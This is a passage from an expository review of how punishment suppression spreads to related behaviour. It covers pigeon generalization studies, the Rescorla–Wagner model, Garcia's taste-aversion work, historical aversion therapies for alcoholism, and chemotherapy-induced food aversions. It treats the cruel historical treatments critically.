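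Contrast also suggests that the simplest version of the specific view, the direct-suppression model, is wrong. The model assumes that each punishment cancels some of the reward for the punished act. If an act earns 40 pellets an hour and its shocks cancel ten of them, it should compete with other acts as if it earned 30. Fontes and others tested the model in 2025 by adding punishment to two rewarded responses. The Behaviorist Book Club reports that choice shifted away from the more frequently punished response, as almost any theory would predict, but that the overall results challenged the model. Punishment can change how a learner divides its time even when it leaves harmless behaviour in place.

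### Sidman's list reconsidered

Fontes and Shahan (2021), in *Punishment and its putative fallout*, checked five of Sidman's warnings about coercion against the available data. The warnings were that suppression is temporary, that people and places linked to punishment become punishing too, that punishment causes escape and avoidance, that it causes aggression, and that people resist those who control them. They found no strong evidence that these problems are necessarily universal, long-lasting or specific to punishment. Only the second and third bear directly on collateral suppression, but arguments about treatment have usually raised all five together.

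The claim that suppression is temporary is the easiest to test, and it is false as a general rule. Solomon found cases of complete suppression as well as full recovery, and Epstein noted that severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects. Sidman was right about many milder punishments, though. Suppression can also depend on place, which protects harmless behaviour elsewhere but also lets the punished behaviour return there. Rats that learn to press for food or alcohol in one box and are then punished in another start pressing again when returned to the first box or put in a third.

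The second concern has a sound laboratory basis, since a signal for shock can itself punish the act that produces it. It is much less certain that therapists become such signals, as Doughty and colleagues found when they looked for clear cases. Schuster and Rachlin's results with pigeons partly support Sidman on escape. The pigeons preferred the place with fewer shocks even when the shocks did not depend on pecking, so a strict contingency would make a clinic less unpleasant mainly by reducing the number of shocks patients receive.

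Aggression is a real effect of punishment but not unique to it. Azrin (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, looked back on experiments from the 1960s in which stopping an expected reward produced physical attacks. A clinic that replaced shock with the withdrawal of privileges might therefore see aggression as well. Resistance to control is the hardest concern to study with animals, because they cannot file complaints with a regulator or campaign to change the law, so evidence on it has to come from institutions.

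The reappraisal's verdict is less reassuring than it may sound. A side effect that harmed only a third of patients would still be a serious objection to a treatment. And if a patient becomes withdrawn after shocks, the harm is no smaller because some other procedure might have had the same effect. Strong evidence is also scarce partly because there has been little research, and Fontes and Shahan ask for more data and for better theories of when lasting side effects should occur. Blenkush and colleagues, defending contingent shock for self-injury, correctly cite Fontes and Shahan as having questioned Sidman's arguments. But Fontes and Shahan also called his concerns reasonable and said that anyone using any form of behavioural control should consider them.

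## The view that suppression spreads by similarity and shared cues

On the intermediate view, suppression spreads from the punished behaviour to others that resemble it or share its cues. A drinker who gets shocks for sipping whisky should lose some of his liking for ginger ale, less of his liking for tea, and none of his interest in football. Estes thought suppression was more general than this, and Azrin and Holz thought it was narrower. The evidence for the intermediate view comes from pigeons pecking at colours and lines and from a mathematical theory of Pavlovian conditioning. Both suggest that the spread depends on resemblance and also on what the learner has found to be safe.

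### Pigeons shocked for pecking at one colour

Honig and Slivka (1964), in *Stimulus Generalization of the Effects of Punishment*, trained three pigeons to peck at a key that lit up in seven colours in random order. The wavelengths ran from 490 nanometres, a blue-green, to 610, an orange. Once the birds pecked equally at all seven, the experimenters began shocking them for pecking at the middle one, a green of 550 nanometres. Pecks at every colour, including that green, still earned food.

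At first, pecking fell across a broad range of colours, including some that had never brought shock. As testing went on, the fall became increasingly concentrated around 550 nm. When the shocks stopped, pecking recovered at every colour, and two of the three birds went back to pecking equally at all of them.

General fear could explain the early sessions, but not why the fall in pecking came to depend on how close a colour was to 550 nanometres. Honig and Slivka thought that suppression probably spread from the punished green to similar colours, while the birds also learned to tell that green from its neighbours. They could learn this because all seven colours kept appearing and only one brought shock. Psychologists had already found similar curves for reward. Tufts University reproduces one of the earliest, from a 1956 experiment in which Guttman and Kalish first rewarded pigeons for pecking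 at the same 550-nanometre colour.

Two years later Honig (1966), in *The role of discrimination training in the generalization of punishment*, tested whether the gradient depends on having a safe stimulus for comparison. He taught pigeons to peck equally at three parallel lines, whatever their angle, and then shocked them for pecking when the lines were vertical. One group, but not two others, also had periods when the key was blank and pecking brought no shock. As the birds recovered from punishment, the group with the blank key pecked least at vertical lines and more at other angles. In the other two groups the gradient was flat.

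This is a problem for the simplest version of the view, that resemblance alone sets the limits. The birds without a safe comparison treated a tilted line just like a vertical one. Their flat gradient shows that the angle made no difference, but not how strongly they were holding back. In the other group, a blank key as the safe comparison was enough to tie the suppression to the lines, and it then weakened as the angle changed, even though those birds never had a chance to learn, while the shocks were on, that tilted lines in particular were safe.

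### How cues share out the suppression

Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule that helps to explain why safe comparisons matter so much. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential. The rule gives the change in what a learner expects from a cue after a single trial:

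ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly the learner expects the aversive event when the cue appears, and ΔV is the change in V on that trial. The numbers α and β are both between 0 and 1; α is larger for more noticeable cues, and β depends on the aversive event. λ is the highest total strength the event can support, and it is greater for a stronger shock and 0 on a trial without shock. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present.

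*Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) explains that the important innovation was ΣV, the combined strength of all the cues on a trial. Earlier theories compared λ with the strength of each cue separately, so every cue could grow to its full strength whatever other cues were present. The Rescorla–Wagner rule uses the same error to update all the cues on a trial. If together they already predict the shock, none of them gains strength.

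Suppose αβ is 0.2 for every cue and λ is 1 when shock comes. T is a target cue, such as the taste of whisky, and C is a harmless cue that comes with it, such as the chill of a drink from the fridge. Both start with an associative strength of 0, and every shock follows the two together. On the first trial, each gains 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. Their total is now 0.4, so on the second trial each gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 and reaches 0.32. The gains keep shrinking as the total approaches 1, and each cue ends near 0.5. Shock never followed C without T, but C alone now suppresses behaviour, so a cold glass of ginger ale would also suppress it because it has the same chill.

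There are two obvious remedies, both using harmless trials in which C appears without T and without shock. The experimenter can mix these trials in during training or give them only afterwards. The table shows the strengths that the rule predicts when the mixed trials strictly alternate:

| Training | T | C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 punished trials with T and C together | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, followed by 10 harmless trials with C | 0.50 | 0.05 |
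| 10 punished trials alternating with 10 harmless ones | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 40 punished trials alternating with 40 harmless ones | 0.98 | 0.01 |

When the harmless trials come afterwards, C falls by a fifth each time and soon approaches 0. T is absent from these trials, so it stays at 0.5. When the harmless trials are mixed in, C loses strength between punished trials, so the total on the next punished trial is below 1 and both cues gain. C then loses most of its gain on later harmless trials while T keeps its own, until C is near 0 and T is near 1. The advantage of mixing is that T ends up twice as strong. With only ten trials of each kind, though, C is lower if the harmless ones come last.

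This is the reasoning behind discrimination training. By the same rule, handing out soft drinks between sessions, as the Shadel staff did, should work better than waiting until treatment has finished. The rule also reproduces the order of events in Honig and Slivka's experiment. With alternating trials, C climbs to 0.32 by the fourth punished trial and then falls, so suppression is broad early on and narrows later. Honig's result with the blank key fits too, if T stands for the lines and C for everything else about the key and the box. The rule fits his other two groups less well. It implies that the lines should have gained some strength even without a safe comparison, which would give a shallow gradient rather than a flat one, unless the lines were far less noticeable than their surroundings.

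### Overshadowing and blocking

Pavlov reported that when a strong and a weak cue came together before an event, the weak one later had no effect by itself, although animals could learn about it when it was trained alone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains this effect, called overshadowing, by having cues divide the available strength in proportion to how noticeable they are. If αβ is 0.3 for T and 0.1 for C, they end at 0.75 and 0.25. A faint harmless cue next to a strong target should therefore pick up little suppression. But a harmless cue that is more noticeable than the target gains most of the strength and leaves less for the target, so a treatment with a vivid setting could produce more collateral suppression and a weaker effect on drinking.

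Overshadowing may be less complete than Pavlov thought. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) found from the Russian records that some of Pavlov's dogs had learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments. Kamin presented a noise and a light together to his own rats from the start, and every rat he tested with each cue separately showed some suppression to both.

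Prior learning about one cue makes a much bigger difference. The rule explains blocking, Kamin's finding that earlier learning about one signal for shock can prevent learning about a second. His rats had already learned that a noise signalled shock, so the noise's strength is near 1, the error is near 0, and the added light gains almost no strength. The rule also predicts partial blocking after less training. In the example above, four trials with the noise alone would bring its strength to 0.59, leaving about 0.41 for the two cues to share. Kamin tried this, and the suppression ratio for the light was 0.26, about halfway between those of rats with no earlier training and fully blocked rats. Tripling the number of trials with both cues did not overcome a full block.

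The order of training matters too. When rats were trained with the noise and light together first and the noise alone afterwards, their ratio for the light was 0.25, so the light kept much of its effect. The rule implies that it should have kept all of it. Kamin attributed the loss to the four extra days before the test, and checked this with control groups. A harmless cue that gains suppression early in training may therefore keep much of it, even if the learner later learns the real target well.

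Kamin also added a light that signalled safety. After 16 pairings of noise and shock, one group received the noise and light together without shock, and another received the noise alone without shock. By the second of these trials, the first group's suppression ratio had risen to 0.31, while the other group's was still 0.02. When Kamin gave the first group the noise by itself after eight trials, their ratio dropped to 0.17, compared with 0.33 in the noise-only group, which showed that the light had protected the fear of the noise from fading.

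The rule explains this by letting strengths fall below 0. If the noise starts at 1 and the light at 0, and they are presented together without shock, both lose strength equally until the noise is at 0.5 and the light at −0.5, which add up to 0. A safety signal can release the target behaviour from suppression just as easily as harmless behaviour. This is a serious drawback in a treatment for drinking if the patient's kitchen becomes the safety signal.

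Pearce and Bouton add a case in which the box competes with the intended cue. In 1968, Rescorla varied the chance of shock during a signal and at other times. Rats learned about the signal only if it raised the chance of shock. When shock is equally likely with and without the signal, the rule predicts that the box gains associative strength between signals and blocks learning about the signal. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a poor contingency makes animals afraid of their surroundings.

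### Where the rule fails

Fear that has faded often comes back. The rule doesn't predict this, because it treats fading as the reverse of learning, so a cue that falls to 0 should stay there. Pavlov knew that fear can return simply with the passage of time. Pearce and Bouton also describe experiments in which animals learned about a cue in one place and had harmless trials with it in another. The response partly returned when the animals went back to the first place or moved to a third. A change of place usually disturbed the original learning much less than the fading. This is the opposite of what we would want for collateral suppression. A patient could easily carry a dislike of ginger ale out of the clinic, while the harmless glasses he drank there might do less to protect him at home.

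A cue's history before treatment also matters. Lubow and Moore found in 1959 that animals were slower to learn about a cue if they had already encountered it many times without consequence. The rule doesn't predict this, because those exposures leave V at 0. Rescorla and Wagner accepted that α might change with experience but gave no formula for it. Familiar soft drinks may therefore be suppressed less than the worked example suggests. So would whisky for someone who has drunk it for twenty years, which would help the sceptics explain why so many treatments had little effect.

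The rule also implies that an absent cue cannot change, which some experiments contradict. Kaufman and Bolles (1981) gave rats shocks after a noise and a light together, then repeatedly showed them the light without shock. The rats' fear of the noise increased, although they had not heard it during the light-only trials. In the worked example, this would mean that harmless trials given afterwards raise T above 0.5, making the late remedy better than it looks. Several other laboratories failed to find the effect in animals, and Kamin's results are also evidence against it. When he let fear of the noise fade after the noise and light had been trained together, the light stayed blocked.

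Animals can also develop an aversion to something that is absent when they fall ill. Holland (1981) trained rats with a tone that signalled food pellets with a distinctive flavour, then played the tone without the pellets and made the rats ill. The rats later found the pellets less attractive. Pellets don't resemble a tone, so suppression had spread through a learned association. If people learn in the same way, a patient could come to dislike something that merely reminds him of the treatment.

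A different difficulty concerns the first trial. At that point ΣV is 0 whether a cue comes alone or with others, so the rule predicts no overshadowing after a single pairing, yet experimenters have found it. Pearce's own theory can explain this. He proposed that animals learn about the whole pattern of cues as a unit and respond to a new pattern according to how similar it is:

similarity = (number of shared features)² / (features of the first pattern × features of the second)

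Suppose that whisky and ginger ale each have ten features and share six. In Pearce's theory, their similarity is 6/10 × 6/10, or 0.36. Tea, which also has ten features but shares only three with whisky, scores 0.09. If each whisky feature instead carried a tenth of the suppression and these amounts added up, ginger ale would get 0.6 and tea 0.3. Pearce's theory therefore predicts a narrower spread. Experiments that test animals with new combinations of cues have supported both theories. Pearce and Bouton suggest that animals may use whole patterns in some situations and separate features in others.

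People don't always show competition between cues either. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, found neither blocking nor overshadowing in a colour-word task when participants weren't instructed to learn. The Rescorla-Wagner rule is still useful, and it has influenced work outside animal research. *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, which lists the model's successes and failures, notes that equivalence to it became a benchmark for connectionist models, a type of simulated neural network. Those models often achieve this equivalence with a training formula called the delta rule.

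### Why nausea spreads to tastes and shock to sights and sounds

John Garcia, an American psychologist, found a more basic limit while studying low doses of radiation. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the exposed rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber, but not from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia and his colleagues suspected that water from the two kinds of bottle tasted slightly different. When they flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, drinking fell sharply.

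Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. Some rats then received shocks, and others became ill from a toxin or X-rays. The experimenters later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made rats avoid pellets by their size, and illness made them avoid pellets by their taste.

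The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this reversal because its α depends only on the cue and its β only on the aversive event. If taste has a higher α than light and noise, it should gain strength faster with shock as well as with illness. To fit the results, a theory needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and event.

The original experiment had no control groups, so it could not rule out that shock might make rats wary of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make them wary of any taste, without their learning a connection. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They avoided an unfamiliar taste 35 minutes after an injection that made them ill, but not six hours later.

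Miller and Domjan then ruled these effects out with a single training trial. Licking produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and shock or illness followed. The next day, the rats that had been shocked were made ill and those that had been ill were shocked, so all the conditioned rats had experienced both. The rats then had three days to lose any fear of the box. When tested, those shocked after the light almost completely avoided the light, and those made ill after the taste almost completely avoided the taste. Rats that had been shocked after the taste or made ill after the light showed no sign of learning. Rats can learn to avoid a taste through shock, as Boland's review also noted, but only under quite different conditions.

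In a clinic, nausea should spread to drinks and foods that taste like the target, and shock should spread to the glass, the room and the therapist's voice. The clinical record would have to confirm this pattern for patients' taste aversions. By this reasoning, the Shadel staff, who used nausea, had more reason to worry about aversion spreading to soft drinks that shared a flavour with alcohol than to those that shared only a cold bottle. The separation is not perfect, since Miller later found that rats made ill after a taste also avoided the spot where the drinking spout had been. Rats whose licks had produced a light did not avoid the spot, so the aversion seems to have spread to the place through the taste.

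### How hard it is to show that a cue controls punished behaviour

A gradient is good evidence about a cue only if the animal slows down before any shock arrives. If every peck at a key of a certain colour brings a shock, a pigeon could peck once, get the shock and wait for the colour to change, without having learned anything about the colour. Its average rate would be very low, just as if the colour had warned it. Doughty and colleagues checked Honig and Slivka's results for this and found that the colour itself had slowed only one of the three pigeons. The experiment also lacked a comparison with shocks that came regardless of pecking, so even that bird may have shown Pavlovian fear of the green light. Honig and Slivka's gradient is therefore weaker evidence than its regular shape suggests.

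An experiment by Weisman (1975) shows that average rates can be misleading. Pigeons earned food for pecking a green key, but when a white line appeared on the green, every peck brought a shock. Weisman then swapped the arrangements for a few one-minute tests. When he showed the white line without shocks, the pigeons started slowly but soon pecked fast. When he gave shocks on the plain green key, they slowed down only after the first shock. Evidently they had been relying on the shock much more than the line to tell when to stop.

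People do the same. O'Donnell and Crosbie took points from participants for every response they made while one horizontal line was displayed, then tested nine lines of other lengths and found no gradient. O'Donnell (1997), in *Stimulus control of human punished behavior*, suspected that losing points had become the signal and made the length of the line irrelevant. Delaying the loss until the line disappeared did not produce a gradient, and neither did taking points only some of the time in another experiment. A gradient appeared only when she deducted all the points at the end of the session, so the lines were the only signal. In *Stimulus control and generalization of point-loss punishment with humans* (2000), she and others again deducted points at the end of the session, and participants responded less to the punished line than to the unpunished one, although both earned money at the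 same rate.

So when punishment is immediate and obvious, a learner may have little need to learn about the cues around it. Doughty and colleagues infer that if a patient uses the punishment itself as the signal to stop, bringing other features of the clinic into the home will not suppress the target behaviour there. For the same reason, harmless behaviour at home should not be suppressed either. But O'Donnell's participants lost only points. A painful shock could make a room frightening through Pavlovian conditioning, even for a patient who uses the shock itself as the signal to stop.

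## Alcohol and food: which tastes and drinks people came to avoid

If people learn as Garcia's rats did, nausea should put them off flavours, and shock should put them off sights and places. Two groups of patients help test this. Doctors deliberately gave heavy drinkers nausea or shocks, usually without a proper comparison group, and cancer patients became sick when chemotherapy happened to follow a meal. The patients' aversions could be too broad, covering ginger ale as well as gin, or too narrow, so that a man who could no longer face whisky drank beer instead, and sometimes no aversion formed.

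### The Shadel patients

At the Shadel Sanatorium, patients tasted alcohol while a drug was making them nauseous, and vomited soon afterwards. Costello reports that the staff used all kinds of wines and spirits. This variety should have spread the aversion across alcoholic drinks, because a patient who had been sick after port, gin and whisky was unlikely to learn that only one of them made him ill. The soft drinks between sessions should have kept the aversion from spreading to non-alcoholic drinks. Costello gives no figures for what patients drank besides alcohol, so it is unclear whether this precaution worked or was needed.

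Lemere and Voegtlin's 1950 follow-up measured abstinence instead. According to Filter's *The Story of Aversion Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder*, a history sympathetic to the treatment, the sanatorium treated 4,468 people between 1935 and 1948 and later got information about 4,096 of them from patients and their families. Forty-four per cent had not drunk since their first treatment. Sixty per cent had stayed abstinent for at least one year, 51 per cent for two, 38 per cent for five and 23 per cent for ten. If all 372 patients missing from the follow-up had gone back to drinking, the 44 per cent would drop only to about 40.

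We cannot tell from these figures whether conditioning was the cause, because there was no comparison group of similar patients who had the same stay, doctors and hopes but no nausea. The patients were also probably not typical drinkers. Lemere and Voegtlin stressed the importance of good motivation. Thimann, who reported that half of his 245 patients recovered after a similar treatment, advised against treating people with a low IQ, a second addiction, a record of serious crime while sober, or no grasp of why they had to abstain. Excluding such people would raise the success rate of almost any treatment.

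Some doctors gave the aversion itself little credit. At the hospital that produced *The Conditioned Aversion Treatment in Chronic Alcoholism*, where social background made so much difference to abstinence, they saw the method as a way to interrupt a patient's drinking long enough to begin intensive psychotherapy. *A review of psychologically oriented treatment of alcoholism* (1975) covered 384 studies and found that the choice of method made no significant difference in the long run. Treated and untreated alcoholics had similar average abstinence rates, though more of the treated ones improved. A review that broad could miss one good treatment among many poor ones, but it gives no reason to attribute Shadel's results to nausea.

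It is better to measure aversion itself than abstinence, because a patient can abstain without disliking alcohol, or dislike it and still drink. *An appraisal of chemical aversion (emetic therapy) approaches to alcoholism treatment* notes that clinicians often reported aversions to alcohol and that physiological measurements later confirmed them. The most useful evidence on how far these aversions spread is *Production and prediction of conditioned alcohol aversion* (2001), which tested 82 hospital patients before and after ten days of nausea treatment. Afterwards, the patients expected fewer good things from drinking and felt more confident that they could resist it. The changes in their behaviour and heart rate were specific to alcoholic drinks.

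The comparison between drinks partly serves as a control. If patients had merely become healthier or more anxious in hospital, their responses to all drinks should have changed. But they knew which drinks the treatment was supposed to make them dislike, which might explain some of the difference.

The sanatorium's successor, Schick Shadel Hospital, produced similar evidence before it closed in 2022. In *The Neurobiological Mechanism of Chemical Aversion (Emetic) Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder*, patients reported mild craving before treatment, aversion after four sessions, and still strong aversion 90 days after discharge. The study admitted only people who craved alcohol, so their average craving would probably have fallen somewhat without treatment, but it is harder to explain the change from craving to aversion that way.

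### Aversions that were too narrow

An aversion to a single drink is of little use to an alcoholic. Quinn and Henbest's 1967 paper on alcoholics has the phrase "partial failure of generalization" in its title. Their patients came to avoid whisky, which the treatment had paired with nausea, but went on to drink other kinds of alcohol.

The same thing happens outside clinics, though the evidence is only anecdotal. Salon (1999) describes people who could no longer stand tequila, Cointreau or blended Scotch after drinking too much of it, and reports that switching to another form of alcohol usually gets round the problem. Alcohol had made these people ill, but they went off the flavour of one drink rather than everything containing alcohol.

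Knowing the real cause of an illness doesn't seem to prevent a taste aversion. In her review *Development of food aversions during illness*, the psychologist Ilene Bernstein (1994) notes that people develop strong aversions to foods they ate before a bout of stomach flu, even when they know the food was not to blame. In the pirate game, many players changed their behaviour as soon as they were told which planet was dangerous. Such information is much less likely to correct a taste aversion, so a patient who goes off ginger ale may still dislike it after a doctor tells him it is harmless.

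Heavy drinkers are often sick after drinking, yet they do not all come to hate alcohol, which is surprising if nausea is so effective at creating aversions. Filter's explanation is that alcohol sedates the brain and so blocks the learning. Bernstein's review includes strong evidence against this, since rats learn taste aversions even when they are fully anaesthetised during and after the dose that makes them ill. She also cites surveys in which 38 per cent of people aged from six to over sixty reported ever having a food aversion, compared with 65 and 57 per cent in two surveys of college students. She suggests that the students' first experiences of getting drunk may partly explain the gap.

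A better explanation is that their usual drink is already familiar, as the cues were to Lubow and Moore's animals. Bernstein calls novelty perhaps the most important factor in whether a food becomes aversive. A student who is sick after her first tequila has never drunk it safely, and a patient might be more likely to develop an aversion to a fruit juice that is new to him than to his whisky.

### Nausea and shock compared

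Costello, writing in the late 1960s, preferred shock to nausea because therapists could time it better. Conditioning was thought to need a gap of no more than about five seconds between the signal and the unpleasant event, and therapists could not time vomiting that precisely. This argument was reasonable for lights and tones but not for flavours, since Bernstein describes strong aversions to tastes that came many minutes or even hours before the illness. Therapists who switched to shock for its better timing therefore did not need to.

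Nausea worked better than electric shock in direct comparisons. *Human classical aversion conditioning* (1977) found that nausea induced in the laboratory reduced people's drinking of a target beverage more than shock did. Around 1980, Cannon, Baker and their colleagues compared emetic treatment with shock in alcoholic patients. The patients given emetics acquired an aversion to alcohol that was detectable in their heart rate, but those given shocks did not. In 1972, Hallam, Rachman and Falkowski had found little physiological sign of conditioned fear in alcoholics after shock treatment.

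This is good evidence for the sceptical view about shock. If shock did not make patients afraid of whisky, they are unlikely to have become afraid of ginger ale because it resembles whisky. They may still have become afraid of the room, the therapist or the electrodes, since a calm response to alcohol does not rule that out. An adult who can see that no electrodes are attached to his arm also has good reason not to fear the glass in front of him.

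Nausea may produce a different kind of avoidance from other unpleasant symptoms. Bernstein describes a survey by Pelchat and Rozin of people who avoided foods because of allergies. Those whose allergy made them nauseous had come to dislike the taste. Those who got hives or mouth sores liked the food as much as ever and wished they could eat it. If shock works like hives, a patient might refuse whisky in the clinic but want it just as much, and he should still like similar drinks too.

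### The drug that stopped patients breathing

Sanderson, Campbell and Laverty thought nausea was too mild and too hard to time, and that a conditioning treatment needed something more traumatic. In Ontario in the early 1960s, they gave alcoholics a drug that paralysed them but left them fully conscious, and put a drink to their lips as the drug took effect. Costello reports that the first 15 patients stopped breathing for 90 seconds on average, and 150 at most.

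The team also published an account of the patients' physical reactions, *Some Effects of Succinylcholine Chloride in Conscious Human Subjects*, by Vandewater, Laverty and colleagues. All of the patients questioned said they found it extremely frightening to be unable to breathe. They also described pain and a fear that they were dying. Several had made weak movements, as if to pull a mask from their mouths, before they lay still. Staff had to help two patients breathe again with a hand respirator.

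The researchers had first tried the drug on themselves and their colleagues, so they knew what it was like. They told patients that it was a possible treatment for alcoholism and that the experience would be highly stressful, but not that they would be awake and unable to breathe. They also didn't tell patients when they would inject the drug. About three weeks later, three patients received it again, this time after an anaesthetic, so that the researchers could compare the effects on heart rate. This second injection had no evident purpose for the patients. The treatment was cruel, and the patients did not meaningfully consent to it, because they did not know they would be suffocated.

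It did change how patients reacted to alcohol. When staff offered them the bottle again after the paralysis, their muscles twitched and their breathing altered at once. In the trial by Madill and others, patients who had received the drug felt nausea, anxiety or breathlessness more often than the rest when they next tried the drink used in treatment, in addition to the distress at pictures and advertisements. But the table shows how little their drinking changed in the three months after treatment:

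| Group | Reported less craving | Completely abstinent |
|---|---|---|
| Drug with alcohol | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Drug without alcohol | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Alcohol without drug | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were small. Still, if learning to link alcohol with suffocation had kept patients sober, the first group should have done best, but it did no better than the patients who were never paralysed.

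The investigators suspected that the treatment had made many patients more tense in general, and that they drank to relieve the tension. This explanation fits Estes's theory, in which fear does not suppress acts that keep pain away, since drinking can be such an act for a frightened alcoholic. If it is right, the treatment made television unpleasant for some patients and gave them a new reason to drink. Others seemed to drink out of hostility towards the experimenters.

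Other teams had no more success. Clancy, Vanderhoof and Campbell found increased abstinence after a year in 88 per cent of 25 patients given the drug and 70 per cent of 17 given only saline, a difference that was not significant. Holzinger, Mortimer and Van Dusen treated 23 men. At follow-up, two were not drinking and two were drinking less. The team concluded in *Aversion Conditioning Treatment of Alcoholism* that these patients did no better than similar ones who had no special treatment.

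### Children who went off an ice cream

Any food aversion that chemotherapy causes is collateral, because the treatment is not meant to reduce any behaviour. Chemotherapy also allows better experiments than the alcohol clinics did, because doctors give the drugs for medical reasons and researchers can choose what patients eat beforehand.

Bernstein carried out the first such experiment in 1978. *Ilene Bernstein and conditioned taste aversions in humans* (Roitman, 2022) describes how she recruited child outpatients whose chemotherapy caused nausea or vomiting. Before treatment, some ate an unusual maple and black walnut ice cream called Mapletoff, while others played with a toy. A second control group ate the ice cream before a kind of chemotherapy that did not upset the stomach. Some weeks later, the children could choose between Mapletoff and a toy. Only 21 per cent of those who had eaten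 it before becoming sick chose the ice cream, against 67 and 73 per cent in the control groups. The gap is large, though the percentages are rough because each group had only 12 to 15 children.

The two control groups rule out lost appetite and boredom with the flavour as explanations. Children who had the same chemotherapy without the ice cream were happy to eat it later, and those who had eaten it without becoming ill still liked it.

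In a second test, months after the single pairing, Bernstein measured how broad the aversion was by offering the children Mapletoff together with another unusual ice cream, Hawaiian Delight. Those who had been sick after Mapletoff ate as much ice cream in total as the others but avoided Mapletoff. The two ice creams were equally cold and similar in texture, and the children ate both with a spoon in the same kind of clinic, so they had evidently come to avoid the flavour and almost nothing else about the experience.

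Aversions in everyday diets are somewhat wider. Degeorge (2023), in *The prevalence of conditioned taste aversions in cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, interviewed 100 patients, 42 of whom reported aversions to a total of 103 foods, or about two and a half each. Roughly half of these aversions had spread to foods that looked, smelled or tasted similar, as the intermediate view predicts, although the interviews cannot show that chemotherapy caused every aversion. The most common aversions were to sources of protein, such as meat and fish. Bernstein found the same tendency and thought that a strong smell combined with a taste might make people more likely to develop an aversion to a food, which would also apply to coffee and chocolate.

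A narrow aversion can look like a general loss of appetite when there is nothing else to eat. Bernstein implanted tumours in rats and gave them a new food for ten days, by the end of which they were eating much less than healthy rats. When she then offered a different food alongside it, they nearly doubled their intake, so much of their apparent loss of appetite was a dislike of the first food. Rats with tumours also ate more when their food changed every three days than when they had the same food throughout, even though that food was very tasty to them at first.

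People can usually eat something else, so the same aversion does them less harm. Bernstein thought fussy eaters were most at risk because they have few alternatives. By the same reasoning, aversion to a few soft drinks would hardly matter to most people but could be a loss for someone newly sober who needs something to order in a pub.

### Giving the nausea another target

If patients will come to avoid some food anyway, it should be one they don't need. In 1987, Broberg and Bernstein tried to shift the aversion away from a meal by giving children strongly flavoured sweets between the meal and their chemotherapy. Children who had the sweets were about twice as likely to eat some of that meal when it was offered again. Researchers call a food used as the sweets were a scapegoat.

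Mattes (1994), in *Prevention of food aversions in cancer patients during treatment*, tested the idea on 209 patients who were having chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. Before their first treatments, some received a fruit drink, halva (a sweet) or a distinctive smell as a scapegoat. Patients who developed an aversion to the scapegoat had 30 per cent fewer aversions to their normal foods than the others. The drink worked best, probably because patients consumed more of it.

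Mattes assigned the scapegoat but could not control who formed an aversion to it, so the patients who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The most likely difference is that they were more nauseous, which should have made them more prone to aversions of every kind, including to their normal foods. The true protection may therefore have been greater than 30 per cent.

The method relies on overshadowing, with the scapegoat as the more noticeable cue. A coconut sweet is strong and unfamiliar, and the patient eats it after lunch, closer to the nausea. The Rescorla–Wagner rule suggests a further benefit if she has the same sweet before every treatment while her meals vary. If αβ is 0.3 for the sweet and 0.1 for each meal, and λ is 1, each new meal gains 0.1 in associative strength without the sweet. With the sweet, the first meal still gains 0.1, but the sweet gains 0.3, so a different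 meal before the second treatment gains only 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. The third meal gains 0.049 and the fourth about 0.034, because the sweet predicts more of the nausea after each treatment.

The same method might protect patients from aversions to places. Many people who have had chemotherapy feel sick before the next infusion begins, often at the sight or smell of the hospital. According to a trial registered with ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, such reactions occur in 30 to 59 per cent of cases despite medication. The researchers planned to give children sweets before each infusion over three cycles, in the hope that an unusual taste would keep the hospital from becoming a signal for nausea. The number of patients who need such help shows that the link between nausea and taste is a matter of degree, and that after feeling sick enough times in the same ward, a person can come to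 feel sick at the sight of the building.

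## Sexual aversion therapy: whether desire changed, and what else was lost

Homosexuality has never been a disorder, so a gay man whose aversion therapy succeeded would have lost a harmless attraction to men and, with it, his best chance of a loving relationship. A drinker, by contrast, might be glad to come to hate whisky. The professions were slow to accept that homosexuality was not a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association removed it from its diagnostic manual in 1973, and the World Health Organization kept it in its classification until 1992, as *Sex, gender and gender identity* notes.

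Hans Eysenck, the London psychologist who did most to promote behaviour therapy in Britain, believed that aversion therapy changed what people felt. *Aversion Therapy in the 1950s and 1960s* (Pilgrim, 2022) quotes him telling an audience in 1972 that it "can change the emotions, where the person himself cannot change them". Sceptics reply that patients' desires seldom changed, and that patients only changed what they did for a while, or what they told the therapist. The sceptics could cite drinkers who showed little conditioned fear after shock treatment. Sexual aversion therapy is a better test of their view, because some investigators measured arousal instead of relying on what patients said.

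### What the therapists claimed

In 1963 Thorpe, Schmidt and Castell described a treatment at Banstead Hospital in Surrey. Mormonr's *Banstead Hospital utilization of electric shocks in gay aversion therapy* reproduces a passage in which they illuminate one of the patient's own photographs of naked men and give him a strong shock through the soles of his feet. The procedure was largely Pavlovian because the picture and the shock came together.

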